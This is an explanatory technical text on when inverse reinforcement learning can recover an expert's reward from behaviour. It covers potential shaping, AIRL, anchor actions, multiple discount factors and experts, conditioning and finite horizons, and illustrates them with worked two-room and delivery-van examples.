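An agent chooses before it knows where its action will lead, so only the average reward over the possible next states can influence its choice. Suppose the switch action in room A works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in A. Raising the reward for a successful switch by 1 and lowering the reward for a failed one by 9 leaves the average unchanged, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The expert's behaviour therefore does not reveal how the reward differs between success and failure, even though the recordings show which switches failed. Skalse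 and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution.

Redistribution also includes arbitrary changes to the reward for transitions that never happen. In the original two rooms, where both actions always work, a reward that depends on the state, action and next state has eight entries. Four of them belong to impossible transitions, such as staying in A and arriving in B. The policy still gives only two constraints, so six numbers are free instead of two. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible.

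| What the observer knows exactly | Changes to r(s,a,s') that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The expert's Q values | Redistribution over next states |
| Soft-optimal policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Optimal policy that uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |

The first row shows that the ambiguity arises in the step from Q values to policy. An observer who could see the Q values could compute the reward r(s,a) from the Bellman equation. A softmax policy reveals only the differences between Q values within each state, so it determines the reward only up to potential shaping. An optimal policy also hides the size of those differences. If the observer has recordings instead of the policy itself, the reward is also undetermined on transitions that the expert can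 never reach from its starting states.

It may seem odd that the Boltzmann-rational expert, which plans as if it will make no further mistakes, leaves the same ambiguity as the soft-optimal one. The reason is that its policy reveals its optimal advantages, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s). The most probable action is the best one and has advantage zero, and the log-odds against it, divided by β, give the rest. For rewards of the form r(s,a), the compatible set is then

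r(s,a) = (1/β)[log π(a|s) − max log π(a'|s)] + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a],

where the maximum is over actions a' and v can again be any function.

But two sets of the same shape need not contain the same rewards. With β = 1/λ, this formula differs from the soft-optimal one by the term −λ max log π(a'|s), which depends on the state. In the two rooms, the expert's most likely action has the same probability in A as in B, so the term is constant and both models allow the same rewards. If the expert chose evenly in A but headed for B nine times out of ten from B, the term would differ between the rooms and no potential could offset the difference, so no reward would be compatible under both models.

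Comparisons between fragments of behaviour can remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues also consider a person who prefers the better of two fragments with a probability that depends on the difference in total reward. If the fragments can have any length, these noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof compares a single step with a fragment of no steps, which has a total reward of zero. With β = 1, a person with the true reward would prefer one step of staying in B to no steps with probability 0.731. Under the rival reward, the probability would be 0.5. Demonstrations don't provide this comparison, because an agent in the MDP cannot choose to take no steps.

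As with demonstrations, the noise in comparisons has to depend on how much the two fragments differ in reward. A person who always picked the better fragment would reveal only how the fragments rank, and Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons leave the reward more ambiguous than noisy ones do.

### Other penalties and constraints

Potential shaping is the only ambiguity only if the penalty has a certain property, which entropy has. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) consider experts that trade reward against any convex penalty on their behaviour, called a regulariser, and that may also have to respect limits, such as a cap on how often they do something dangerous.

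They describe behaviour by μ(s,a), the discounted share of time that the expert spends taking action a in state s. The expert's problem is then to maximise Σ r(s,a)μ(s,a) − f(μ), where f is the regulariser. The sum is linear in μ, so the problem is an ordinary convex optimisation. Provided that some permitted behaviour satisfies all the constraints with room to spare, the compatible rewards for a smooth f are all those of the form

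r = ∇f(μ) + potential shaping + C − E.

Here C is any non-negative combination of the costs whose limits the expert has reached. E can take any non-negative value on state–action pairs the expert never uses and is zero on the rest.

For the soft-optimal expert without constraints, ∇f(μ) is λ log π(a|s) and both C and E vanish, so the formula reduces to that of Cao and colleagues. If f is zero, the formula instead gives the rewards compatible with an optimal expert.

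E vanishes under entropy because the slope of −q log q grows without bound as an action's probability q approaches zero, so a soft-optimal expert gives every action some probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any differentiable regulariser whose slope becomes infinite as behaviour approaches the boundary, such as relative entropy, has the same effect. The sparse Tsallis entropy does not meet this condition, because it amounts to penalising half the sum of the squared probabilities, whose slope stays finite.

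The two-room example shows the difference when that squared penalty replaces the entropy bonus. If the gap g between the Q values is below 1, the expert takes the better action with probability (1 + g)/2. The true reward gives a gap of 0.5, so the expert heads for B with probability 0.75, and an observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping. If the reward for B were 2 instead, the gap would be 1 and the expert would always head for B. It would do the same if the reward were 3 or 300, so the recordings would give only a lower bound on the gap, even if the observer knew that the reward depends only on the room.

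Constraints can hide the size of a preference even when the expert values entropy. An example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour has one state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 2 and λ = 1. Without a constraint, the expert takes the better action with probability 0.88. If a safety rule caps that probability at 0.75, the expert takes the action with probability exactly 0.75.

An observer who doesn't know about the rule computes a reward difference of log 3 ≈ 1.10, when the true difference is 2. The rule accounts for the missing 0.90, since subtracting 0.90 from the action's reward would produce the same behaviour without any rule. An observer who knows about the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10. Similarly, a driver who keeps exactly to the speed limit may want to go faster, but an observer can't tell how much faster.

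Both complications matter for human data, since people follow rules and may never consider some actions. If an action never appears in 10,000 visits to a state, that is too little data to tell whether its probability is zero or one in a million. Under entropy, the missing action has a very low Q value that more data would eventually reveal. Under the squared penalty, its Q value could be anything below a threshold, and more data would never narrow the range.

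## Which restrictions on the reward make it unique?

A soft-optimal expert's policy leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward, and only one of these degrees of freedom is a harmless constant. To determine the rest from one expert in one environment, an observer has to assume something about the reward. Machine-learning researchers often assume that it depends only on the state. Economists usually assume that the reward for one anchor action is known in every state.

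### What a state-only reward has to satisfy

If every action in a state earns the same reward, that reward can't explain why the expert prefers one action to another. The preference must come entirely from where the actions lead. Pick any action a₀ for comparison. The immediate rewards cancel from the gap between two Q values, which leaves

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(a₀|s) = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a₀]) for every s and a.

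Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward produces the policy if and only if some function v solves all these equations. If the reward is state-only, the expert's value function solves them. Conversely, if v solves them, then λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a] is the same for every action, so it is a state-only reward that produces the policy.

There are |S|(|A| − 1) equations but only |S| − 1 effective unknowns, because adding a constant to v changes none of the equations. For most policies the equations have no solution, so the data can contradict the assumption.

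In the two-room example, the log-odds of heading for B are 0.5 in both rooms, and γ is 0.5. Both equations then say that v(B) − v(A) = 1. The rewards follow:

r(A) = log 0.378 + v(A) − 0.5v(A) = 0.5v(A) − 0.974

r(B) = log 0.622 + v(B) − 0.5v(B) = 0.5v(B) − 0.474

Their difference is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the true difference.

Now suppose the expert heads for B with probability 0.622 from A but 0.9 from B. The equation for room A still gives a value difference of 1, but the one for room B gives 4.39, so no state-only reward produces this behaviour. With finitely many recordings, the two estimates would differ slightly even if the true reward depended only on the state. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares in such cases, which keeps the inferred reward's dependence on the action small.

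But the equations can agree even when the assumption is false. They also agree under the rival reward, which gives 1 for moving to B and −1 for moving back. If that were the expert's real reward, an observer who assumed a state-only reward would wrongly conclude that the reward for staying in B is 1 higher than for staying in A.

### When the solution is unique

Suppose that two functions solve the equations, and call their difference w. Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

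E[w(s')|s,a] = E[w(s')|s,a₀] for every s and a.

Every matrix P_a − P_a₀ sends constant vectors to zero. Cao and colleagues show that the state-only reward is unique up to a constant if and only if constant vectors are the only ones that all these matrices send to zero.

A constant w only adds a constant to the reward, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. A non-constant w changes the reward by w(s) − γE[w(s')|s,a₀]. Where w is highest, this change is at least (1 − γ) max w, since the next state cannot have a higher w. Where w is lowest, the change is at most (1 − γ) min w. The change therefore differs between the two states, so two state-only rewards that differ by more than a constant explain the same policy.

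An observer who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition before recording any demonstrations, because it involves neither the policy nor the reward.

### Linked states

When transitions are deterministic, the condition depends only on which states can be reached from each state. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state leads to both in one step, possibly by different actions. If X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is also linked to Z. An MDP is reward-decomposable if all its states are linked.

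In a deterministic environment, the equation for w requires w to have the same value at any two next states the expert can choose between. If chains of such pairs link all the states, w must be constant. Otherwise, w can take a different value in each linked group. So in these environments, a state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the MDP is reward-decomposable. The two rooms meet this condition because A leads to both A and B.

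The reward is not unique in environments that alternate between two sets of states. For example, a delivery van starts at a depot, drives to shop 1 or shop 2, and always returns to the depot. The shops are linked because the depot leads to both, but no state leads to both the depot and a shop. With γ = 0.5, λ = 1, and rewards of 0 at the depot, 0 at shop 1 and 1 at shop 2, the van chooses shop 2 with probability 0.622.

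Add 1 to the depot's reward and subtract 2 from both shops' rewards. Each step at the depot now earns 1 more, and the shop visit that follows costs 2 more, which is worth 1 after discounting. The changes cancel on every trip, whichever shop the van visits. (A van that starts at a shop loses 2 in total, but it loses the same 2 whatever it does next.) The policy is unchanged, yet the depot has gone from joint worst place to best:

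| | Depot | Shop 1 | Shop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Changed reward | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The observer can still learn that shop 2 is worth 1 more than shop 1. If the van could wait at the depot for a step, the observer could also compare the shops with the depot. The depot would lead to itself and to both shops, which would link all three states and make the reward unique up to a constant.

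When transitions are random, links between states are not enough to make the reward unique. Cao and colleagues give the extreme case of an MDP with only one action, where all transitions may be possible but the expert never makes a choice. The reward can also fail to be unique when the expert does have a choice. Suppose there are three states, X, Y and Z, and two actions. From every state, one action leads to X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the other with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. All three states are linked, but both actions lead to Z with the same probability, so Z's reward could be anything without affecting the expert's behaviour.

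Cao and colleagues show that links suffice if, in every state, the expert has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. Linear combinations of these probabilities can then isolate each next state, as if transitions were certain. The example with X, Y and Z doesn't meet this condition because it has three next states but only two actions.

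### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known method built on the state-only assumption is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed to find rewards that still work after the transitions change. It trains two models against each other. One is a policy that generates its own steps in the environment. The other is a classifier, called the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the policy:

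D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s)).

Here π is the current policy, and training rewards it for steps that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The score f has a fixed form, with two functions to be learned:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The intention is that g will become the reward and h the value function.

If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert and the best discriminator can do no better than chance, so D = 1/2 everywhere. That requires exp f = π(a|s), or f = log π(a|s). Kang points out that counting the expert's choices could give the same quantity. Adversarial training computes it without a model of the transitions, but adds no information about the reward. Whether g is the true reward depends on whether log π can be split into a reward and a value function in only one way.

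Kang proves that it can under four conditions. The true reward and g must both be state-only, transitions must be deterministic, all states must be linked, and training must reach the exact optimum. Let T(s,a) be the next state, and let λ = 1. A soft-optimal expert has log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so at the optimum

g(s) + γh(T(s,a)) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(T(s,a)) − V(s).

Write Δ = h − V and δ = g − r for the errors in the two learned functions. The equation becomes

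δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(T(s,a)) = 0 for every action a.

In a given state, only the last term could vary with the action, so Δ must have the same value at all the next states the expert can choose between. Since all states are linked, Δ equals some constant c everywhere. Then δ = (1 − γ)c, and g is the true reward plus a constant.

Fu and colleagues proved this deterministic result, but they also stated a theorem for random transitions that requires only that all states be linked. They argue in the proof that all the next states of a given state must have the same potential. With random transitions, however, the equations require only that the average potential be the same for every action. The example with X, Y and Z is a counterexample, because all its states are linked and yet raising the reward in Z leaves the policy the same. Cao and colleagues write more mildly that the role of actions in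 the condition is not precisely stated and that the condition is insufficient on some readings. *f-IRL* (2020) has the same gap, because it claims to recover a state-only reward up to a constant and refers the reader to this theorem for the proof.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to repair the theory by replacing links with a condition on a single matrix. They average the transition probabilities over the expert's choices to get a matrix P, and require P − I to have rank |S| − 1. Their argument applies only as γ approaches 1, and the averaging discards the comparisons between actions, which are the only evidence about the reward. The condition is also not sufficient. In the delivery van example, P − I has the required rank of 2, but the observer still cannot compare the depot with the shops.

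### What goes wrong without each condition

If g may depend on the action, the reward is again determined only up to shaping. In the two rooms, g could be the rival reward and h its value function, and f would still equal log π(a|s) at every step. Fu and colleagues observed this in randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only actions taken in one state earned a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped reward when g could also depend on the action. When they changed the transitions, the state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the shaped reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

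The transitions in that experiment were random, so the deterministic theorem doesn't apply, but Cao and colleagues' condition probably explains the success. Four actions in 16 states give 48 equations for 15 differences in value, and when the transition probabilities are drawn at random, these equations almost never have a non-constant solution for w.

Random transitions also cause a problem for AIRL that is unrelated to uniqueness. The score f depends on the next state, which the expert didn't know when choosing an action. Suppose switching in the two rooms fails 10% of the time. An agent that stays in A and one that tries to leave but fails both go from A to A, so both steps get the score g(A) − 0.5h(A). At the exact optimum, that score would have to equal both log π(stay|A) and log π(switch|A), which is impossible because the expert prefers to switch. A state-only reward is still identifiable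 here, since the log-odds in A equal 0.5 × 0.9 × (v(B) − v(A)).

Kang describes a later variant that replaces h(s') with its average under a learned transition model. This removes the mismatch, but the reward is still unique only if the condition on w holds.

If some states are not linked, h can be off by a different constant in each linked group. In the van example, AIRL could reach its exact optimum with either reward in the table.

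The last condition is exact training. Until the policy matches the expert, f partly reflects the current state of the adversarial training between policy and discriminator. Fu and colleagues found that the reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, so they kept training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. They also used AIRL to learn a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. On the damaged robot, a policy trained on the learned state-only reward scored 130, one trained on the true reward scored 316, and one copied from the healthy robot scored −59. The learned reward was clearly useful, but the gap between 130 and 316 is large for a method whose ideal version recovers the reward up to a constant.

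The most basic difficulty with assuming a state-only reward is that many rewards depend on the action. Rawat and Rust write that economic applications rarely satisfy the assumptions of deterministic transitions and state-only rewards. For example, two shoppers may be in the same state when one buys a product and the other leaves without it, but only the buyer's reward is affected by the price.

### Anchor actions

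With anchor actions, economists can let the reward depend on the action. John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance is a standard example. In Kang's account, the anchor action is replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine is specified in the model and need not be estimated from behaviour.

Write a_s for the anchor action in state s, and suppose its reward is zero. Kang sets out the recovery of the other rewards, due to Magnac and Thesmar, in three steps. The log-probabilities first give the gaps between Q values:

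Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_s) = λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(a_s|s).

This leaves one unknown Q value in each state, that of the anchor action. The softmax formula says that Q(s,a_s) = V(s) + λ log π(a_s|s). Because the anchor action earns nothing immediately, its Q value is also γE[V(s')|s,a_s]. Setting the two equal gives an equation in V alone:

V(s) = −λ log π(a_s|s) + γE[V(s')|s,a_s].

Unlike the soft Bellman equation, this one is linear. It has the form of a value equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and earns −λ log π(a_s|s) at each step. With P₀ as the transition matrix under the anchor actions and ℓ as the vector of values λ log π(a_s|s), the only solution is

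V = −(I − γP₀)⁻¹ℓ.

The remaining Q values follow from the gaps, and the rewards from

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')|s,a].

This works with random transitions and does not require linked states. In the van example, an observer who knew the rewards of driving from the depot to shop 1 and of returning from each shop could compute the reward of driving to shop 2.

Anchors can also help AIRL when rewards depend on the action. Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader can always quit, and Lee and colleagues set both the reward for quitting and the value of having quit to zero. That fixes the potential, so AIRL can recover the reward for reading on even though it depends on the action.

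### A false anchor in the two rooms

Suppose an observer of the two-room expert assumes that staying put is worth 0 in both rooms. This sounds reasonable, since an agent that stays does nothing, but it is false: staying in B earns 1. The linear equations are

V(A) = 0.974 + 0.5V(A), so V(A) = 1.948

V(B) = 0.474 + 0.5V(B), so V(B) = 0.948

The rewards for switching are then

r(A,switch) = −0.474 + 1.948 − 0.474 = 1

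r(B,switch) = −0.974 + 0.948 − 0.974 = −1

This is exactly the rival reward, so nothing in the demonstrations warns the observer that the anchor is wrong.

We can calculate the error that any false anchor causes. Let W(s) be the total discounted true reward that the expert would earn by taking the anchor action forever from state s. Subtracting the observer's equation for V from the correct one shows that the inferred value function is V − W. The inferred reward is therefore the true reward shaped by the potential −W. In the two rooms, staying forever earns 0 from A and 2 from B, so the potential is 0 in A and −2 in B, which is the potential that produced the rival reward.

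A false anchor is harmless if it is wrong by the same amount in every state. For example, if the anchor action really earns 5 in every state, W is constant, and assuming it earns zero subtracts 5 from every reward. So the observer needs to know how the anchor's reward differs from state to state, but not its overall level.

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true of behaviour, since every policy that gives each action positive probability fits some reward with the assumed anchor, but the assumption does restrict the reward. Setting one reward to zero in one state is a choice of units, but setting a reward to zero in every state adds |S| − 1 further assumptions about the expert. Rawat and Rust more accurately call the assumption "far from innocuous". The anchor supplies exactly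 as many restrictions as there are free numbers, so no equations are left over to test it. A state-only reward does leave some, as the example of the expert who headed for B nine times out of ten from B showed.

Econometricians have encountered the same problem in other models. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) warns that some answers that look unique are unique only under the chosen normalisation, and that percentage changes are especially risky because the choice of zero affects the denominator. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed in 2014 that the usual normalisation biases predictions about the effects of changing the transitions or the discount factor, but not predictions about the effects of adding a known amount to profits.

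An observer can also fix an average of rewards instead of the reward of one action. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that the reward is unique if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. Assuming that choosing by coin toss earns zero on average in each room gives yet another answer for the two-room expert:

| Assumption | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch |
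|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only reward, with A set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Staying earns 0 in both rooms | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Switching earns 0 in both rooms | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The two actions average 0 in each room | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Staying earns 0 in A and 1 in B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each assumption gives a single reward, and all of these rewards make the expert head for B with probability 0.622. Only the assumptions in the top and bottom rows are true of this expert, and only they return the true reward. To choose one of them, the observer needs a reason from outside the demonstrations.

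## Does observing the expert under different conditions make the reward unique?

Observing the expert under a different discount factor or different transition probabilities, with the same reward, can sometimes replace a state-only assumption or an anchor action. Many of the rewards that fit the expert's first policy do not fit the second.

In the two-room example with γ = 0.5, the true reward and the rival reward (1 for moving to B, −1 for moving back) both make the expert head for B with probability 0.622. Suppose the observer also records a more patient expert with the same reward and γ' = 0.9. Under the true reward, being in B is worth 1 more than being in A, so the log-odds of heading for B are 0.9 and the probability is 0.711. Under the rival reward, being in B is worth 1 less. Moving there gives an immediate reward of 1, but the patient expert gives more weight to the lower value that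 follows, so the log-odds are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the probability is 0.525. A hundred visits to each room are enough to distinguish the two probabilities.

### Value-distinguishing pairs

Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Take two MDPs with the same states and actions but different discount factors, transition probabilities or both, and write E' for averages under the second set of transitions. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equations

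Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')|s,a] = Ψ(s) − γ'E'[Ψ(s')|s,a] for every s and a

hold only when at least one of the functions Φ and Ψ is constant.

Cao and colleagues prove that if a pair is value-distinguishing, the two soft-optimal policies for a shared reward determine that reward up to a constant. The proof relies on potential shaping being the only ambiguity. Suppose r₁ and r₂ both explain both policies. Then r₂ − r₁ equals the left-hand side above for some Φ, because both rewards explain the first policy, and the right-hand side for some Ψ, because both explain the second. Since the pair is value-distinguishing, Φ or Ψ must be constant, and shaping with a constant potential adds the same number to every reward.

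The condition is also necessary. If non-constant Φ and Ψ solve the equations, adding either side of them to the true reward changes neither policy. This changes the reward by more than a constant, because shaping with a non-constant potential never adds only a constant.

For the two rooms, let D = Φ(B) − Φ(A) and D' = Ψ(B) − Ψ(A). Comparing the two actions within a room gives γD = γ'D'. Comparing staying in B with staying in A gives (1 − γ)D = (1 − γ')D'. Adding these equations gives D = D'. Substituting this into the first equation gives γD = γ'D, so D is zero whenever the discount factors differ. Shaping can then change the reward only by a constant, so the reward is unique up to that constant.

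In Cao and colleagues' numerical experiment, six runs matched one expert's policy but missed the true reward. They repeated the experiment with the policy of a second expert added, whose discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.95. All six runs then recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before.

### A test by rank

The definition is hard to check directly, and Cao and colleagues did not check it in their experiment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a calculation. The calculation places the matrices I − γP_a and I − γ'P'_a side by side for each action a, then stacks the results for all actions into a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| −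 1, which is one less than the number of columns because the constant remains undetermined. A third expert adds |S| columns, along with rows that compare the third expert with the first, and raises the required rank to 3|S| − 1.

If only the discount factor differs, the test becomes simpler. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors suffice exactly when constant vectors are the only ones that every matrix P_a − P_a₀ sends to zero. This is the same condition that makes a state-only reward unique. To see why it suffices, subtract the equations for two actions, which leaves

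(P_a − P_a₀)(γΦ − γ'Ψ) = 0.

So γΦ − γ'Ψ is constant. By the original equations, Φ − Ψ is then constant too, and since γ ≠ γ', both functions must be constant. An observer can therefore record a second expert with a different discount factor instead of assuming a state-only reward, and let the reward depend on the action.

The delivery van, which always alternates between the depot and a shop, fails this test as well, however patient its driver is.

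Sometimes it takes three experts with different discount factors, rather than two, to determine the reward up to a constant. In an example from Cao and colleagues, state 1 leads to state 2 or state 3, state 2 leads back to state 1, and state 3 leads to state 2. The expert only has a choice in state 1, so each discount factor gives one number, the log-odds of that choice. The reward has four entries, one for each possible move, which leaves three unknowns once we ignore the constant. Two discount factors are therefore too few, but any three different ones are enough.

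Rolland and colleagues applied the test to several pairs of simulated environments:

| Environment | States | Rank | Rank needed | Unique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions, 5 actions | 18 | 35 | 35 | Yes, up to a constant |
| Grid with random slips | 100 | 199 | 199 | Yes, up to a constant |
| Firm choosing investment | 400 | 552 | 799 | No |
| The same firm, reward built from 3 known features | 400 | 803 | 803 | Yes, exactly |

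The random environments passed with all 100 random seeds. In the grid, one expert slipped to a random neighbouring square 20% of the time and the other 40%, but they were otherwise the same. The recovered reward included the different penalties for moving in different directions. Using experts who slipped equally often but had different discount factors also worked.

Identification fails for the firm partly because its productivity fluctuates independently of anything it does. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous and prove that it prevents identification with any number of experts. A farmer's decisions, for example, can't reveal whether he enjoys sunny days, because they don't change how many there are. But this explains only a small part of the firm's case. With 20 levels of productivity, it accounts for 19 of the 247 free numbers that a rank of 552 leaves besides the constant.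 The others probably arise because the two environments are so similar. They differ only in the size of the productivity shocks, and investment has the same effect on capital in both.

The last row adds the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of the firm's sales, its remaining capital and its investment. No weighted sum of these is a nonzero constant, so the additive constant in the reward is also determined.

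### Conditioning

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer for exact policies. With estimated policies, it also matters how close the matrix is to failing the test.

The two rooms show the difference. Consider rewards under which heading for B brings the same immediate gain x in both rooms, as it does under the true reward (x = 0) and the rival (x = 1). For such rewards, D = V(B) − V(A) does not depend on the discount factor, and the log-odds of heading for B are x + γD. If the two experts' log-odds are ℓ and ℓ', then

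D = (ℓ' − ℓ)/(γ' − γ).

With exact policies this gives (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1, and then x = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is the true reward. But if the estimate of ℓ' is off by ε in both rooms, the inferred D is off by ε/(γ' − γ), and the observer infers the true reward shaped by a potential that differs between the rooms by that amount. The error is 2.5ε when γ' = 0.9 and 100ε when γ' = 0.51.

At γ' = 0.51, an error of −0.02 in the log-odds is enough to turn the true reward into the rival. The expert heads for B with probability 0.6248 under the true reward and 0.6201 under the rival. After 10,000 visits to a room, the standard error of the estimate is still 0.0048, about as large as the difference between them. The reward is identifiable with either value of γ', and any consistent estimate of the policies will eventually lead to it, but the same accuracy requires well over a thousand times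 as many visits with γ' = 0.51 as with the other value.

A linear system that magnifies small errors in this way is called ill-conditioned. Cao and colleagues propose measuring this by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The ratio uses the second smallest because the smallest is always zero here, due to the constant. In the two rooms, the ratio is about 7.5 with γ' = 0.9 and about 250 with γ' = 0.51.

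Errors in the transition probabilities matter too, since a tiny error can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues prove that the test remains valid if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds

ε √(2|A|) max(γ, γ'),

where ε now bounds the error in each transition matrix. For the two rooms this allows an error of up to about 0.18 with γ' = 0.9, but only 0.009 with γ' = 0.51.

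*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same problem geometrically. The rewards compatible with each expert form a flat set, like a line or a plane, and the true reward lies where the sets meet. If the sets are nearly parallel, a small error moves the meeting point a long way. The paper measures the angles between the sets for different transition laws. The first angle is always zero because the sets share the direction that adds a constant to the reward. The larger the second angle, the better the inferred reward works in a new environment.

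The same angle is about 15 degrees for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and less than half a degree for 0.5 and 0.51. If γ stays at 0.5 but the controls are rewired so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" doesn't, the angle is 53 degrees, so this would be a better second experiment than either change of discount factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these angles to construct sets of test environments that differ by a chosen amount.

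### Tasks that end

An expert that knows when its task will end changes its policy as the end approaches, so one expert in one environment provides several policies for the same reward.

If nothing follows the last step, only immediate rewards matter there. In the two rooms, the true reward is the same for both actions, so on the last step the expert heads for B with probability 0.5. Under the rival reward the probability is 0.731, because heading for B gains 1 in room A and avoids a penalty of 1 in room B. One step earlier, both rewards give the usual 0.622. Observing the last step therefore has the same effect as observing a second expert with a discount factor of zero. Many recordings of just two steps, all starting in A, would be enough to identify the reward. The second step shows the immediate gain from heading for B in each room, and the first then shows how much more B is worth than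 A.

This works only if the reward stays the same from step to step and the observer knows what the expert receives at the end. If the rival reward included a penalty of 2 for finishing in B, the expert would be indifferent on the last step too, and the two rewards would again produce the same behaviour at every step.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions for identifying the reward in deterministic environments with a fixed starting state. In these environments, the probability that a soft-optimal expert follows a path is proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward (at λ = 1). The demonstrations therefore determine the differences in total reward between paths. Whether these differences also determine the reward of each step depends on how varied the paths are.

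The paper calls an environment coverable if, after some fixed number of steps T₀, the agent could be at any state–action pair. If the agent can get from every pair to every other, coverability is necessary for identifying the reward up to a constant, and it is sufficient when the horizon is at least 2T₀. Such an environment is coverable exactly when no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. The delivery van's environment is not coverable, because all its loops have even length. Adding a single action that leaves the agent where it is would make it coverable, because that action is a loop of length one. The paper therefore recommends that neuroscientists who want to infer what mice value from their paths through a maze use a maze in which the mouse can stay still.

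The method can fail to identify the reward when transitions are random. In the paper's counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random state, so the expert chooses its actions uniformly even if one state has a much higher reward than the others.

Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and any known final reward, under two conditions on a task of T steps. The first, full access, requires every state to have a positive probability of being the state at the last decision. The second, full action-rank, concerns the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Each sequence of actions gives a vector of these numbers, and the vectors must span all |S| dimensions.

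The last policy leaves one unknown per state, the value v(s) at the last decision. For any sequence of actions, working backwards gives the value of the starting state as a known number plus the sum over s of v(s) times the expected visits to s. All sequences must give the same starting value. If there are |S| independent vectors of expected visits, these equations determine v up to one number, which corresponds to the constant in the reward. If full access holds but full action-rank doesn't, the reward is not unique.

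The example with states 1, 2 and 3 meets both conditions. It has one loop of length two and another of length three, and Cao and colleagues consider a task with T = 7 and no discounting. Starting in state 1, one possible path visits states 1, 2 and 3 respectively 3, 2 and 2 times, another 3, 3 and 1 times, and a third 4, 3 and 0 times. These vectors of visit counts are linearly independent, so the reward is unique up to a constant, even though two discount factors were not enough in the same environment. The expert's policy in state 1 depends on how many steps remain, which supplies the extra equations. However, the observer must estimate a separate policy for each number of remaining steps, which requires many separate recordings instead of a single long one.

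### Experiments on an optimal expert

Observing an optimal expert under different conditions can reveal more than which action is best, because the observer can look for the point at which the expert switches to another action. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of d states, with a reward that depends only on the state.

Their procedure first finds the best and worst states by having the expert choose between states in pairs. Many pairs fit into a single environment, so this takes about log d rounds. For every other state, the expert then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.

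Suppose that A is worth 0, B is worth 1 and a third room, C, is worth 0.3. If the expert in C is offered an even chance of A or B, it gambles, so C must be worth less than 0.5. If the chance of B drops to one in four, it stays, so C must be worth more than 0.25. Each choice halves the interval that contains C's value. Because one environment can test all the states at once, the number of environments needed for an accuracy of ε grows only like log(d/ε). This procedure recovers the reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

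Few experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best single-maze method was still off by more than 5 on some square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible reduced the largest error to 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. The optimal expert didn't reveal the scale here either; the fitting procedure capped rewards at 10, which was also the true maximum.

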